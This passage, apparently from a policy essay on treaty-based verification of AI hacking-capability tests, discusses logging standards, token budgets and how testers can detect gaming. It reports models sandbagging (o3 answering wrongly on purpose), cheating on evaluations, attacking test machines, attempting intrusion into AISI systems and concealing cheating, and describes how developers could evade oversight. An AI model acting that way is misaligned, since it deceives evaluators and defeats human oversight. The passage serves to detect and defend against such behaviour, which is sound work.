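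Several published standards cover parts of this list. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. A report should state the exact model version, the number of runs, and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. It has to state the limits on time and tokens only to get full credit, so it can meet the minimum without giving a budget. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist and found that the industry did not document well how testers got their results from the models.

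The International Network's guidance asks testers to keep full logs and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings. It does not cover agent tests, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. For agents, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the log also include the conditions for stopping a run and the grader's instructions and decision. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) adds that an analyst should know the token limit and the maximum number of iterations. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common file format for recording who ran a test, the settings and the result, so two laboratories could exchange records without converting them by hand. A drafter can borrow from all of these, but none would be enough on its own for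 a long hacking test.

Developers will object that the logs contain trade secrets and working attacks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. A treaty could use the same arrangement, provided the developer cannot veto the adjudicator's conclusions. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

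### How a developer can stay just under the line

A developer that knows the budget can design a model to fail within it. It could train the model to work slowly and write long notes, so that a task takes 60 million tokens instead of 45 million. An attacker could later restore the speed with a better prompt. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning about companies that supply their own safety evidence.

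Testers can look for this by running some attempts past the official limit. A model that gains five points per doubling and scores 29% at 50 million tokens should score about 34% at 100 million. If it scores 45%, the developer would need to explain the difference. The extra successes don't count towards the threshold, but under the combined treaty they could rebut the presumption that the state may deploy. With results for many models, the treaty body can also check whether unusually many score between 27% and 29%.

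The developer might also give the testers a weaker version of the model than its customers use. The International Network warns that different providers can serve the same model with different abilities, for example because they compress it to save computing power or limit how much text it can take in. Testers can run a few ordinary benchmarks on the test and public versions and investigate any substantial gap. They should also check that the safeguards were off.

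Leaked tasks can distort a score in either direction. If the answers enter a model's training data by accident, the score is too high and the state may lose a harmless system. A developer that has the tasks can also train the model to fail them while keeping the underlying skill. This risk is realistic because developers sometimes fund the tests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 questions that Epoch AI held back.

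Fresh tasks are the best check in both cases. If a model scores 45% on the official suite and 25% on new tasks of equal difficulty, it has probably seen the answers. If the scores are reversed, somebody may have trained it to fail. Logs can also help, because a model that submits the right string after two commands did not find it by breaking in. The US government has started to test models on data that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with models that process images, though, so a treaty body would have to build its own hacking tasks.

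### When the model underperforms or cheats

A model may also underperform without any instruction from its developer. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, so it should give wrong answers on purpose. From an ordinary score, testers would have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. They could see the real reason in the logs because the model wrote its reasoning down, which they can't count on. The International Network notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

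Behaviour can give further clues. A model should be investigated further if it fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind, or if it scores well below its predecessor. Testers can also present the same tasks once as a safety test and once as routine security work. If the model succeeds in 25% of 1,000 attempts under the first description and 35% under the second, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the adjudicator should use the higher figure.

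Cheating is more common, and it usually raises the score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes broke the rules of its hacking tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked the computer they were running on or probed the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. At that rate, about 141 of Laboratory B's 1,000 attempts would involve cheating.

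How testers count cheating attempts can matter more than the token budget. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate, it got about 11 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A rule covering systems with a horizon of at least 40 hours would apply to the model if cheating attempts were left out or counted as successes, but not if they were counted as failures.

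For the treaty, testers should close the loophole and repeat the affected attempts. Repeating 141 attempts would cost about $1,400. Until then, they can calculate the score twice, counting the cheating attempts first as failures and then as successes. If both scores are on the same side of 30%, the cheating does not affect the verdict. The adjudicator should still tell the parties about any successful attack on the testers' own systems, since a model that can break into a government laboratory has shown some of the ability the clause is about.

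Testers have to find the cheating first. The models AISI tested did not reliably disclose it when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI uses another model to scan the logs and has people review transcripts before it publishes capability results. NIST advises testers to state clearly what an agent may do, which makes violations easier to recognise. Clear rules would also help an adjudicator, because the parties could not argue afterwards about whether a shortcut was allowed.

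### New products built on a cleared model

After a model passes, its developer can sell a higher-compute version, like Gemini 3 Deep Think. Even a modest increase in compute can matter. Goemans and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Such a product is easy to spot when the developer advertises it, because its price per question will be several times higher and the developer will usually publish better scores. For less visible changes, Caparelli Piochi proposes that testers run dangerous capability tests at the largest reasoning budget customers can set. A developer that hosts its model can also check its usage records for customers whose runs exceed 50 million tokens. If many do, the limit in paragraph 2 no longer describes how people use the model.

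Outsiders are harder to watch, because they can build something new around a model without the developer's permission. In autumn 2025, as Goemans and colleagues recount, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Paragraph 9 covers software that becomes public, through the tasks that the model had narrowly failed. For private software, the treaty body would depend on developers to report misuse that they detect on their own servers. If a model's weights are published, nobody can detect such misuse.
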